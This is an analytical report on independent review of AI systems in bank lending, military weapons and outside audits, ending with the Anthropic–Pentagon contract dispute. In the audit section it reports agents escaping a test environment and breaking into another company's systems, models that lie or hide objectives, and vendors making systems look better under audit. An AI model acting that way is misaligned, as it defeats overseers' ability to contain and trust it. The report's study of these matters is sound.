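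Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the two forms of human control that the framework distinguishes. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves each output before the bank acts on it. A human "on the loop" watches the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The practical ability is harder to ensure than the authority. If an agent processes 600 applications an hour and a supervisor needs three minutes to understand one, the supervisor can examine about 3% of them.

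Few banks seem to know how well human review of generative AI works. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports a survey in which only one in five banks used tools to formally monitor the effectiveness of that review, tracking measures such as how often reviewers detected errors. These banks included four of the six global giants that responded, so the practice is more common among the largest banks. The sample was small, apparently about 30 banks.

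The framework lets the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing vary with the system's importance. It recommends monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which is sensible because an average can hide a single disastrous payment by an agent. It also suggests that a bank keep a complete inventory and require approval at important stages of a system's life. It lists independent challenge and internal audit as ways to show that the controls still work.

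All of this could support a good technical gatekeeper, but does not require a bank to have one. An examiner who learns that nobody independent has tested a lending agent can ask why, but cannot cite the framework as a standard the bank has broken. Morrison Foerster still thinks the framework gives banks some insight into what examiners may consider. Many banks will probably prepare answers to examiners' likely questions, so the framework may have more influence than its legal status suggests.

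### What mortgage buyers ask of lenders

Federal guidance for banks does not cover nonbank lenders. State regulators license and examine those lenders, and in September 2026 they issued a guide to AI for their examiners. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may put the most direct pressure on nonbank lenders, because a lender that cannot sell its loans will soon run out of money to lend. Freddie Mac's requirements are in section 1302.8 of its guide for lenders. Fannie Mae's requirements took effect in August, some months after Freddie Mac's.

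Besides written policies and a yearly review, Fannie Mae requires lenders to measure and manage the risks of their AI and to comply with its information security rules. Lenders' policies must "incorporate the characteristics of trustworthy and ethical AI/ML". Fannie Mae's letter, as issued in April, did not define these characteristics, name a test that a system must pass or set a maximum error rate. It also did not require an independent person to approve a system before use. Because a lender's risk management has to reflect its own tolerance for risk, the lender could easily accept a model that refuses too many fruit pickers.

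The disclosure requirement has more potential. If Fannie Mae asks, a lender must promptly report what types of AI it uses, how and why it uses them, what safeguards it has, and any other information Fannie Mae requires. Fannie Mae could therefore ask 100 lenders that use the same income model for its error rates, broken down by type of work. By pooling the results, it could find a fault that no small lender had enough cases to detect.

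Fannie Mae would then meet most of the conditions for an effective gatekeeper. It has expert modellers, a contractual right to information and the power to stop buying a lender's loans. It is less independent, because it has a weaker interest in finding wrongful refusals, and it is not obliged to ask lenders for anything.

### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. The provider, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, prepare technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a number. A bank that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. Before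 first using it, the bank must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. These duties add to the right to an explanation under Article 86.

Under the act, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses whether the system meets the requirements, then declares that it does. No outside body has to approve it. A bank that develops its own model is therefore both the provider and the first reviewer, much as it would be in the United States.

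The EU and the United States differ mainly in what can happen if the review is poor or missing. A European authority can demand the documentation, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An American examiner needs evidence of a broken law or an unsafe practice. European applicants will have to wait for this protection, though, because the EU has postponed the duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

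### The argument over flexible guidance

American regulators avoid detailed rules for two main reasons. Practices that suit one bank may not suit another with different models and customers. Regulators also think AI is changing too fast, according to Stanley (2026) in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. A detailed rule written for the chatbots of early 2025 would have barely covered agents that can now complete a day's work by themselves.

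A critical commentary in American Banker agrees that the 2011 guidance did not fit language models, and that applying it rigidly was slowing down careful use of them. Validators who expect a model to give the same answer to the same input and come with full documentation of its data will struggle with a language model from an outside supplier. But the commentary objects that the agencies removed the old framework for these systems without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests a language model and who challenges the results, and the bank will have to guess which answers are good enough. The OCC's November framework has since given national banks some idea of what examiners will ask, but not of which answers they will accept.

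The commentary also notes that GAO found the 2011 guidance to be legally a rule, despite its label. Banks therefore had good reason to treat it as compulsory, and cautious banks may treat the new documents the same way. If so, flexible guidance will restrain only the careful banks. Stanley argues that banks must deal with the risks even when regulators say nothing about them.

*Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) also reports warnings from risk managers that US authorities are using banks' internal auditors in place of supervisors, which could compromise independence. Auditors know the bank far better than a visiting examiner does, but they depend on it for their jobs, as did the risk managers at JPMorgan who did not feel able to challenge the traders. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior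 Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the new limits on examiners' criticism of banks because she fears they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI.

The regulators are probably right not to prescribe particular tests, which would soon be out of date, but that doesn't justify letting each bank decide whether to have its lending systems independently tested. A short rule could require an independent person to test every system that materially affects who gets a loan, and to send examiners the results, including the bank's best estimate of the rate of wrongful refusals. The bank could choose the methods, so the rule would still make sense for new kinds of model. Testing would be expensive for small banks, although several using the same product could share a reviewer. In April the three agencies said they planned to ask the public for information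 about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They could use that request to find out what such a rule would cost.

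## Technical review in defence

The Pentagon puts a new weapon through more formal checks than a bank applies to a credit model, and some of the reviewers can reject the weapon. But which checks apply depends more on the product than on the software inside it. Suppose a contractor sells two products that use the truck classifier from the earlier example, which misses 1% of trucks in the open and 21% of those under netting. One is mapping software that marks probable enemy trucks for an analyst. The other is an attack drone that flies to an area, finds a truck and dives into it without human approval.

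### From purchase to fielding

Engineers start with developmental testing, comparing a product with its specification while the contractor can still change the design. If the specification sets an error limit for trucks under netting, the engineers should find the 21% error rate and send the classifier back, but if it sets only an overall limit of 3%, the classifier passes.

In operational testing, ordinary troops use the product in realistic conditions while other people try to defeat it, and someone will probably try netting. The armed services run these tests, but the Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the plans and assesses the results for programmes on its oversight list. By law, a major weapon cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its tests to the secretary of defense and Congress. The director can therefore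 delay a weapon and embarrass the officials who want it, but cannot veto it.

Military lawyers also review each new weapon. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a particular military target. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews in countries that have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined, but its own rules require them. A lawyer who finds a weapon illegal can in effect stop its purchase. Whether the drone is legal depends partly on how often it would mistake a bus for a truck, and the lawyers have to get that figure from the testers. The lawyers also judge the weapon's intended use in general, so their approval does not cover any particular strike.

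Finally, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before fielding, which means giving them to troops for real operations.

| Check | Attack drone | Mapping software | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Yes | Yes | Programme managers |
| Operational testing | Yes | Depends on how the Pentagon buys it | Leaders of the service; the test office can delay |
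| Legal review | Yes | Probably not, unless it counts as part of a weapon | Military lawyers, in effect |
| Senior review | Yes, with exceptions | No | Three senior officials |

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for the senior review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the review with the under secretary for research before full development begins, and with the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

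At the first stage the officials examine the design. If the drone cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or ask an operator for instructions. The designers must also have accounted for risks to anyone who is not a target. At the second stage the officials check that testers have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including likely enemy countermeasures. They also check that operators can understand it and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

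The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the three officials would have to decide what rate of mistaken attacks is acceptable.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This is a better trigger than the yearly schedule that American banks used to follow, because a new review could be required as soon as an enemy starts hiding trucks under netting. However, someone in the service that owns the weapon has to notice the change and admit that it is substantial.

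Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision, where a sudden attack may leave no time for individual decisions. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in November 2026 to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these counter-drone weapons probably qualify for the exemption already, which leaves ordinary testing and legal review as the main checks on them.

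Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, are also exempt. A particular column of trucks counts as a specific group, but a model of truck does not. The drone therefore needs the senior review if a unit will send it to hunt for any truck of that model, but not if an operator will always select a column first, even though the software could be identical.

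Commanders may not switch from the second use to the first without approval. Like a bank's limits on a model, this restriction is much more dependable if the software enforces it. According to an article in Just Security, people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The article recommends tighter definitions instead of a complete overhaul of the directive.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defence authorisation act for 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers.

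The senior reviewers have more authority than any bank validator, and nobody in the Pentagon has much excuse for withholding data from them. They are not specialists, but a working group that includes lawyers, AI staff and the test office advises them. They are weakest on independence, because all three answer to a secretary who may want the weapon quickly, and everyone in the working group is a government employee or serves in the armed forces. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having such procedures but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

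Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. If the reviewing officials had never refused a weapon, that could mean either that they approve everything or that the services withdraw bad designs before submitting them.

### Software that recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. If the contractor built the mapping software into a missile launcher, the software would become part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because that category includes weapons that identify and rank targets for an operator. It would then need realistic testing but no senior review. Sold separately, the same software is arguably not a weapon, in which case the directive would not cover it.

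The directive's 2023 text requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it does not define, and sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without a further human decision. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive one "has always been in the loop".

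In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive should cover more software. They point out that the directive's definition is based on what a system does, but people in the military still apply it mainly to weapons that fly and explode. The software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs hundreds of drones may soon make the decision to strike. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven, an example of such software, a formal long-term programme. Maven was built mainly for intelligence and targeting, and it cannot yet direct thousands of drones.

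Bondar and Mande propose defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They add that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The mapping software fits only the second description, because it can lead to a kill but an analyst still has to approve the target. The second description could also include a program that sends fuel to a bomber base, and the three officials could not review everything of that kind.

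A narrower change would probably protect more people. The Pentagon could keep the senior review for systems that attack by themselves and require independent operational testing of any software that recommends targets. The tests would have to cover the databases as well as the classifier. In 2026, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because outdated data still labelled it a military site. Testing the missile alone would not have revealed the outdated label.

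### The operational test office

Congress created the independent test office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defence gun failed tests. Its director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, in addition to which it would have 15 military staff and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

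Hegseth said he was making the cuts because the office had functions that were redundant or not required by law, and because they would save $300 million a year and improve the forces' readiness. The redundancy argument has some merit, since the services already test their own weapons. But the service that tests a weapon is usually also the one that wants it, so a second opinion is useful for much the same reason that banks separate validators from developers.

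The congressional audit office (GAO) published *Weapon Systems Testing* in June 2026. The staff who assess individual programmes told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because the Pentagon had stopped the work of the contractor that managed the database.

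The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Part of the fall was due to programmes finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than to staff cuts. Defense News reports that staffing recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. That still left almost four programmes per post, compared with about two before the cuts. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, but expanded its work on cyber and space.

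The gap is widest for fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 of them, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Some of the rest may be too simple to need an independent tester, but staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic operational testing of an attack drone however it is bought, so a fast-track drone should still be tested, though the tester might not come from outside the service.

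GAO found no case in which a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts. This offers limited reassurance, because the office that would normally document such a fault lost most of its staff.

Critics in Congress dispute the Pentagon's reasons for the cuts. In August 2026, members of both armed services committees wrote to Hegseth, complaining that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts and asking who had calculated the savings (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also noted that the office had lost senior civilians whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the generals and admirals in charge of weapons programmes. The 2026 authorisation act already requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and the signatories think the Pentagon is breaking that requirement.

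The test office is still legally independent, but the secretary has reduced its expertise, access to data and influence without changing the law that created it. A bank's executives could weaken their validators in the same way. Congress could make it harder to weaken the test office by setting a minimum number of expert staff in law, though it would have to revise the number as weapons and testing methods change.

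### The argument for speed

Hegseth has been open about accepting more risk when buying weapons. In a November 2025 speech, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is that a careful test can also lead to deaths if troops have to fight without the weapon during the test.

Suppose a device that jams enemy drones would save two soldiers a month but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 30 people. A three-month test would certainly find any such fault. Six soldiers would die during the delay, and testing would save an average of three people, so the army should send the device now. If the fault would kill 100 people, testing would save an average of ten, and the army should test first. The right choice in this example depends on how many people the fault would kill. It also depends on whether the army counts everyone who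 might die, since the fault may kill people other than its own soldiers.

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three memoranda setting an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. Hegseth made a more general claim in the strategy, telling commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so the instruction concerns systems that may do something other than what commanders want, which is a more serious problem than an occasional error.

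The claim is plausible for a program that drafts supply orders, because a clerk can correct a bad order the next day. It is much less plausible for the attack drone, because nobody can undo a strike on a bus. A strategy for a whole department could have distinguished between these two uses.

Hegseth also told commanders to manage adoption rates as "decisive variables". A writer for Inkstick objects that this measures success by how fast the department adopts technology rather than whether it works. The objection is fair, and the measure also affects reviewers. Senior leaders receive monthly progress reports, so they will see a delayed launch within weeks, but a mistaken strike that a reviewer prevented will not appear in any report.

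On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The deadline for the update was 3 September, so a newer version may have changed some of the rules in the 2023 text. Yearly reviews are sensible for a technology that changes so quickly, but 90 days left little time to study the effects of any changes.

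A week after Trump's order, Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego added that a host country might close its bases to US forces after such an incident. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into causing an incident.

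Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to reject a drone that might attack their own troops, but less reason to find out how often it mistakes a bus for a truck in a foreign city. An outside reviewer is most useful for catching errors like the second one.

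Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets NSPM-11 and an executive order from the same week as a move by the administration towards closer control of advanced AI. Bondar and Mande note that NSPM-11 requires the AI systems themselves to be controllable, so that people can monitor the results and take corrective action. Whether these measures lead to stricter reviews will depend on what the revised directive requires of testers.

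The Pentagon is also changing who buys its drones. Hegseth wants a single Autonomous Warfare Command to take charge of the services' scattered drone programmes and to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the planners are asking Congress for powers to buy equipment as the services do, but they say the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The 2023 directive lists which organisations must test autonomous weapons and submit them for senior review. Most commands appear in it only as users, so a revised version should specify who will test and submit the drones that the new command buys.

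### What Congress has added

The 2026 authorisation act created a steering committee of senior officials to study where advanced AI is heading and how the Pentagon should control it. It also ordered a team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027. The framework covers models in general and not only weapons, so it could fill part of the gap in Directive 3000.09 by setting a standard for the classifier in both the drone and the mapping software. But the department's own officials will write and apply it, so it would do little to make the review independent.

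Congress is considering stronger rules for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would write the existing senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This may be the draft's most valuable provision, because the review now rests on a directive that a secretary can rewrite without Congress. The draft would also require weapons to record the data and logic they used to select targets, which would help an investigator reconstruct a mistaken strike. A central repository would collect failures and near misses.

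The draft bans the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon, but not its use to choose nuclear targets. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds some specifics, such as a way for operators to stop an attack. At the same time, the senators urge the Pentagon to use AI and autonomy as much as possible. They would also make the test office responsible for checking that these weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

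These provisions are not yet law. By mid-October the full House of Representatives had passed its version of the 2027 act, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, describes the act as almost done.

### Named officers in Britain, and the European exclusion

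The British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on "dependable" AI, JSP 936, is broader. It covers AI throughout defence, including both the mapping software and the drone. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its AI meets the ministry's ethical principles. Project teams must assess the ethical risks, and the more dangerous the project, the more senior the person who must accept its risks. Separately, British lawyers review new weapons under Article 36, because Britain has joined the 1977 protocol.

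Naming one officer makes it harder for everyone in a project to assume that somebody else checked for netting. That officer should have good access to the project and enough rank to delay it. But the officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and may know more about ethics or management than about error rates. Britain has no close equivalent of an independent test office with a legal duty to report to the legislature. JSP 936 is internal policy, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament.

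The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap for European armed forces, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not who makes it, so if the contractor also sold its classifier to a police force, the act could apply to that sale but not to the army's copy. European armies therefore depend on national rules and, in countries that have joined the 1977 protocol, on Article 36 reviews.

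### What inspectors and legislators can examine

The public cannot see most military test results, so oversight depends on people with security clearances, mainly government auditors and the legislature's defence committees. Between January and June 2026, GAO auditors examined the test office by comparing staffing records from before and after the cuts, reading internal documents and interviewing officials. They established that the office had lost capacity, which nobody without such access could have shown as clearly. They did not test any weapons, so their findings are evidence about procedure. The findings came 13 months after Hegseth's order.

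Legislators can ask about anything, but they cannot always get an answer. Gallego's letter to Hegseth and the letter members sent in August, which contained 26 questions, both asked for a reply within two weeks, but neither could compel one. Congress had also ordered the test office to report within 60 days on how the cuts affected its work, and by May 2026 the report was overdue. A committee can issue a subpoena and Congress can withhold money, but both need a majority willing to confront the Pentagon.

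Outsiders now have fewer sources. For decades the test office published an unclassified annual report on major weapons, which let journalists and outside engineers check whether the Pentagon had fixed known faults. By 31 July 2026 the department had removed all of these reports from the office's website, though the law still requires an unclassified version for Congress. According to Crowell & Moring, NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which was the basis for the yearly lists of high-impact military AI. Officials must now write a new policy on AI in national security systems, which could restore the lists.

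Congress could get better evidence from tests already done. GAO has asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository of test data instead of relying on the contractor's. With the raw results in one place, a cleared statistician at GAO could pick ten AI systems at random each year and recalculate their error rates for each condition. The statistician would find the truck classifier's high miss rate under netting only if the testers had put some trucks under nets.

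## Bought systems, outside audits and the vendor's power to refuse

A lender that licenses a credit model usually sees only what the vendor agrees to show, whereas a government statistician with a security clearance can, in principle, see a weapon's raw test results. Fannie Mae tells lenders to hold vendors to standards no less protective than their own, but a lender with 40 employees can hardly inspect a large software company. An outside auditor could do the inspection once for all the vendor's customers, if the vendor allows enough access and the auditor is willing to report bad news.

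### What each kind of access can establish

The simplest way to test a bought model is to send it cases and read its answers, which requires only what researchers call black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need more than this. Auditors may need white-box access to the model's internal calculations, and what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls outside-the-box access to material such as training data, source code and internal documents. The table applies these levels to the earlier model that halves seasonal workers' income.

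| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The uses, test results and limitations the vendor reports | Whether the reports are accurate, and how the model treats groups they omit |
| Queries | The income the model gives for bank statements the auditor chooses | Why it halves some incomes, and whether customers get the same model |
| Model internals | Which features of a statement lower the figure, and some signs of concealment | Why the developers built it that way |
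| Training data, documents and staff | That the developers chose to discount short jobs, and whether they knew the effect | How the model will perform on next year's applicants |

Queries alone would expose this fault. The auditor could write 50 pairs of bank statements with the same yearly pay, one from a permanent job and one from a few months of harvest work, and compare the model's income figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends query access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it works on any kind of model and produces evidence about the actual system. But a vendor can make a system look better under audit than in use, so the paper goes too far in treating the answers as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice.

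The benefit of extra access depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access.

In the first experiment, the auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. For the larger auditors, more queries reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, since the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

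Access mattered far more when the auditors had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's genuine answers. Auditors that saw only yes-or-no predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing all its internal layers raised it by about another 0.11. Even then, the auditors would have missed many false reports.

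The third experiment tested whether auditors could recognise lies by four language models. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, the auditors reached an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. But even with full access and the most data, the AUC fell from 0.99 on the type of lie used in training to 0.67 on other types. A gatekeeper should therefore be wary of a vendor's "lie detector" that has passed only its developer's own tests.

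The first two experiments used small artificial models with five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial systems, but the general pattern is still useful in negotiations. A lender worried about discrimination should ask for more queries, while an army worried about concealment should insist on seeing the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

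Vendors have reason to resist outside audits, because even query access can help a rival copy a model or extract some of its training data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more restrictive, although some publish details of their models. Having auditors work on the vendor's premises and take no files away would reduce the risk of leaks.

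The adopter also has evidence that an auditor at the vendor's office might miss. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a business using another company's model typically holds the instructions it gave the model and the logs of its answers, but not the weights or training data. If a lender instructs a sound model to ignore jobs an applicant held only briefly, an audit of the vendor will find nothing wrong.

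### What a cryptographic proof can show

A vendor may run a cheaper model than the one an auditor approved, and cryptography offers a way to detect the switch. The vendor publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing the weights would change the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the weights. The auditor tests the committed model. Later, the vendor attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof shows that the committed model produced that answer from that input, without revealing the weights. The lender's software checks the proof and compares the commitment with the one the auditor approved. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system of this kind that proves each layer of a language model separately, so that many computers can share the work.

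A proof takes much longer to produce than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. A mortgage applicant could easily wait six minutes, but a language model runs once for each token (a word or part of a word), so proving a 500-token summary of the application would take more than two days at that rate. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model nearly twice as large.

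*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much faster method, which commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds and lets the customer check it in about 12. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and covers only part of the calculation, the values along a path through the network. It also shows the customer some of the weights, which a vendor may not accept.

A vendor can also prove a result about a finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies an outcome of training by proving a single evaluation of the model, so the computation needed does not grow with the length of training. Producing the certificate took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. Better hardware may well shorten these times. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviewed 20 designs for chips and other hardware that speed up such proofs, and found that only three had been tried on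 machine learning. A traditional credit model needs far fewer calculations than a language model, so lenders could probably use these proofs for credit scores first.

A proof covers only the specified calculation. In the fruit picker's case, it would confirm that the approved model read her bank statements and halved her income. If the vendor proved that its model was 98% accurate on a committed set of test cases, the proof would not show that the set contained enough seasonal workers. Cryptography can therefore remove the need to trust that the vendor ran the approved model, but people still have to choose an adequate test.

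### Who pays the auditor

Credit-rating agencies before 2008 show what can happen when the seller pays for the review. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could go to another. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis later reported that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The agencies' models also contributed, because they underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, so even an honest auditor using them would have misled investors.

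An AI vendor that hires its own auditor creates the same temptation, and the auditor's mistakes may be harder to discover. Investors eventually found out which mortgage securities failed, but a lender rarely learns which applicants it wrongly refused. A credit rating also had a roughly agreed meaning, unlike the bias audits under New York's hiring law.

One remedy is accreditation, in which an official body checks auditors' skills and can expel those who do poor work. This would help a small lender that cannot judge an auditor's skills itself, but the vendor would still choose and pay the auditor.

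A regulator could instead assign the auditor and collect the fee from the vendor. The US Senate voted for a similar scheme for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law called for a study first and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set the scheme up. Good evidence for the idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with factories' pollution auditors. They assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment alone would achieve. A smoke reading is also easier to recheck than an AI audit.

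An audit standards board could set common methods and inspect auditors' work. Congress created one for company accounts in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. A board for AI audits could require every audit of an income model to report errors by the applicant's type of work. But it would have to update its standards often, and large vendors would lobby to keep them easy to meet.

The best arrangement would probably combine assigning auditors with common standards, since a well-paid independent auditor can still ask the wrong questions. Upstart agreed with its critics on who would monitor its lending model, which gave the monitor another source of independence. That approach requires critics organised enough to negotiate.

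### Outside audits in 2026

Laws in New York City, California and the European Union now require some audits or related assessments, and proposals in Congress would add requirements for the companies that build the most advanced models. But *Frontier AI Auditing* found that developers still decide who gets access to those models and often allow only queries.

A recent investigation shows how narrow outside scrutiny can be, even after a serious incident. Autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.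 California's reporting law did not apply because it defines critical incidents too narrowly.

Six days of access is still much better than a company's press release. But the investigators had little control over what they examined or published, and a small lender asking about an income model would have much less public pressure on its side. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators with deep access inside companies and more outsiders who are more independent but see less. A regulator could use both, with outsiders checking some of the insiders' findings.

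### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A vendor can also refuse to let customers use its product for certain purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this with the Pentagon.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

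In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon refused any restriction beyond the law.

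On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

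| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the defence code, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which concerns manipulation by "any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, and it did not need to have bad motives |
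| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, by 2-1 |

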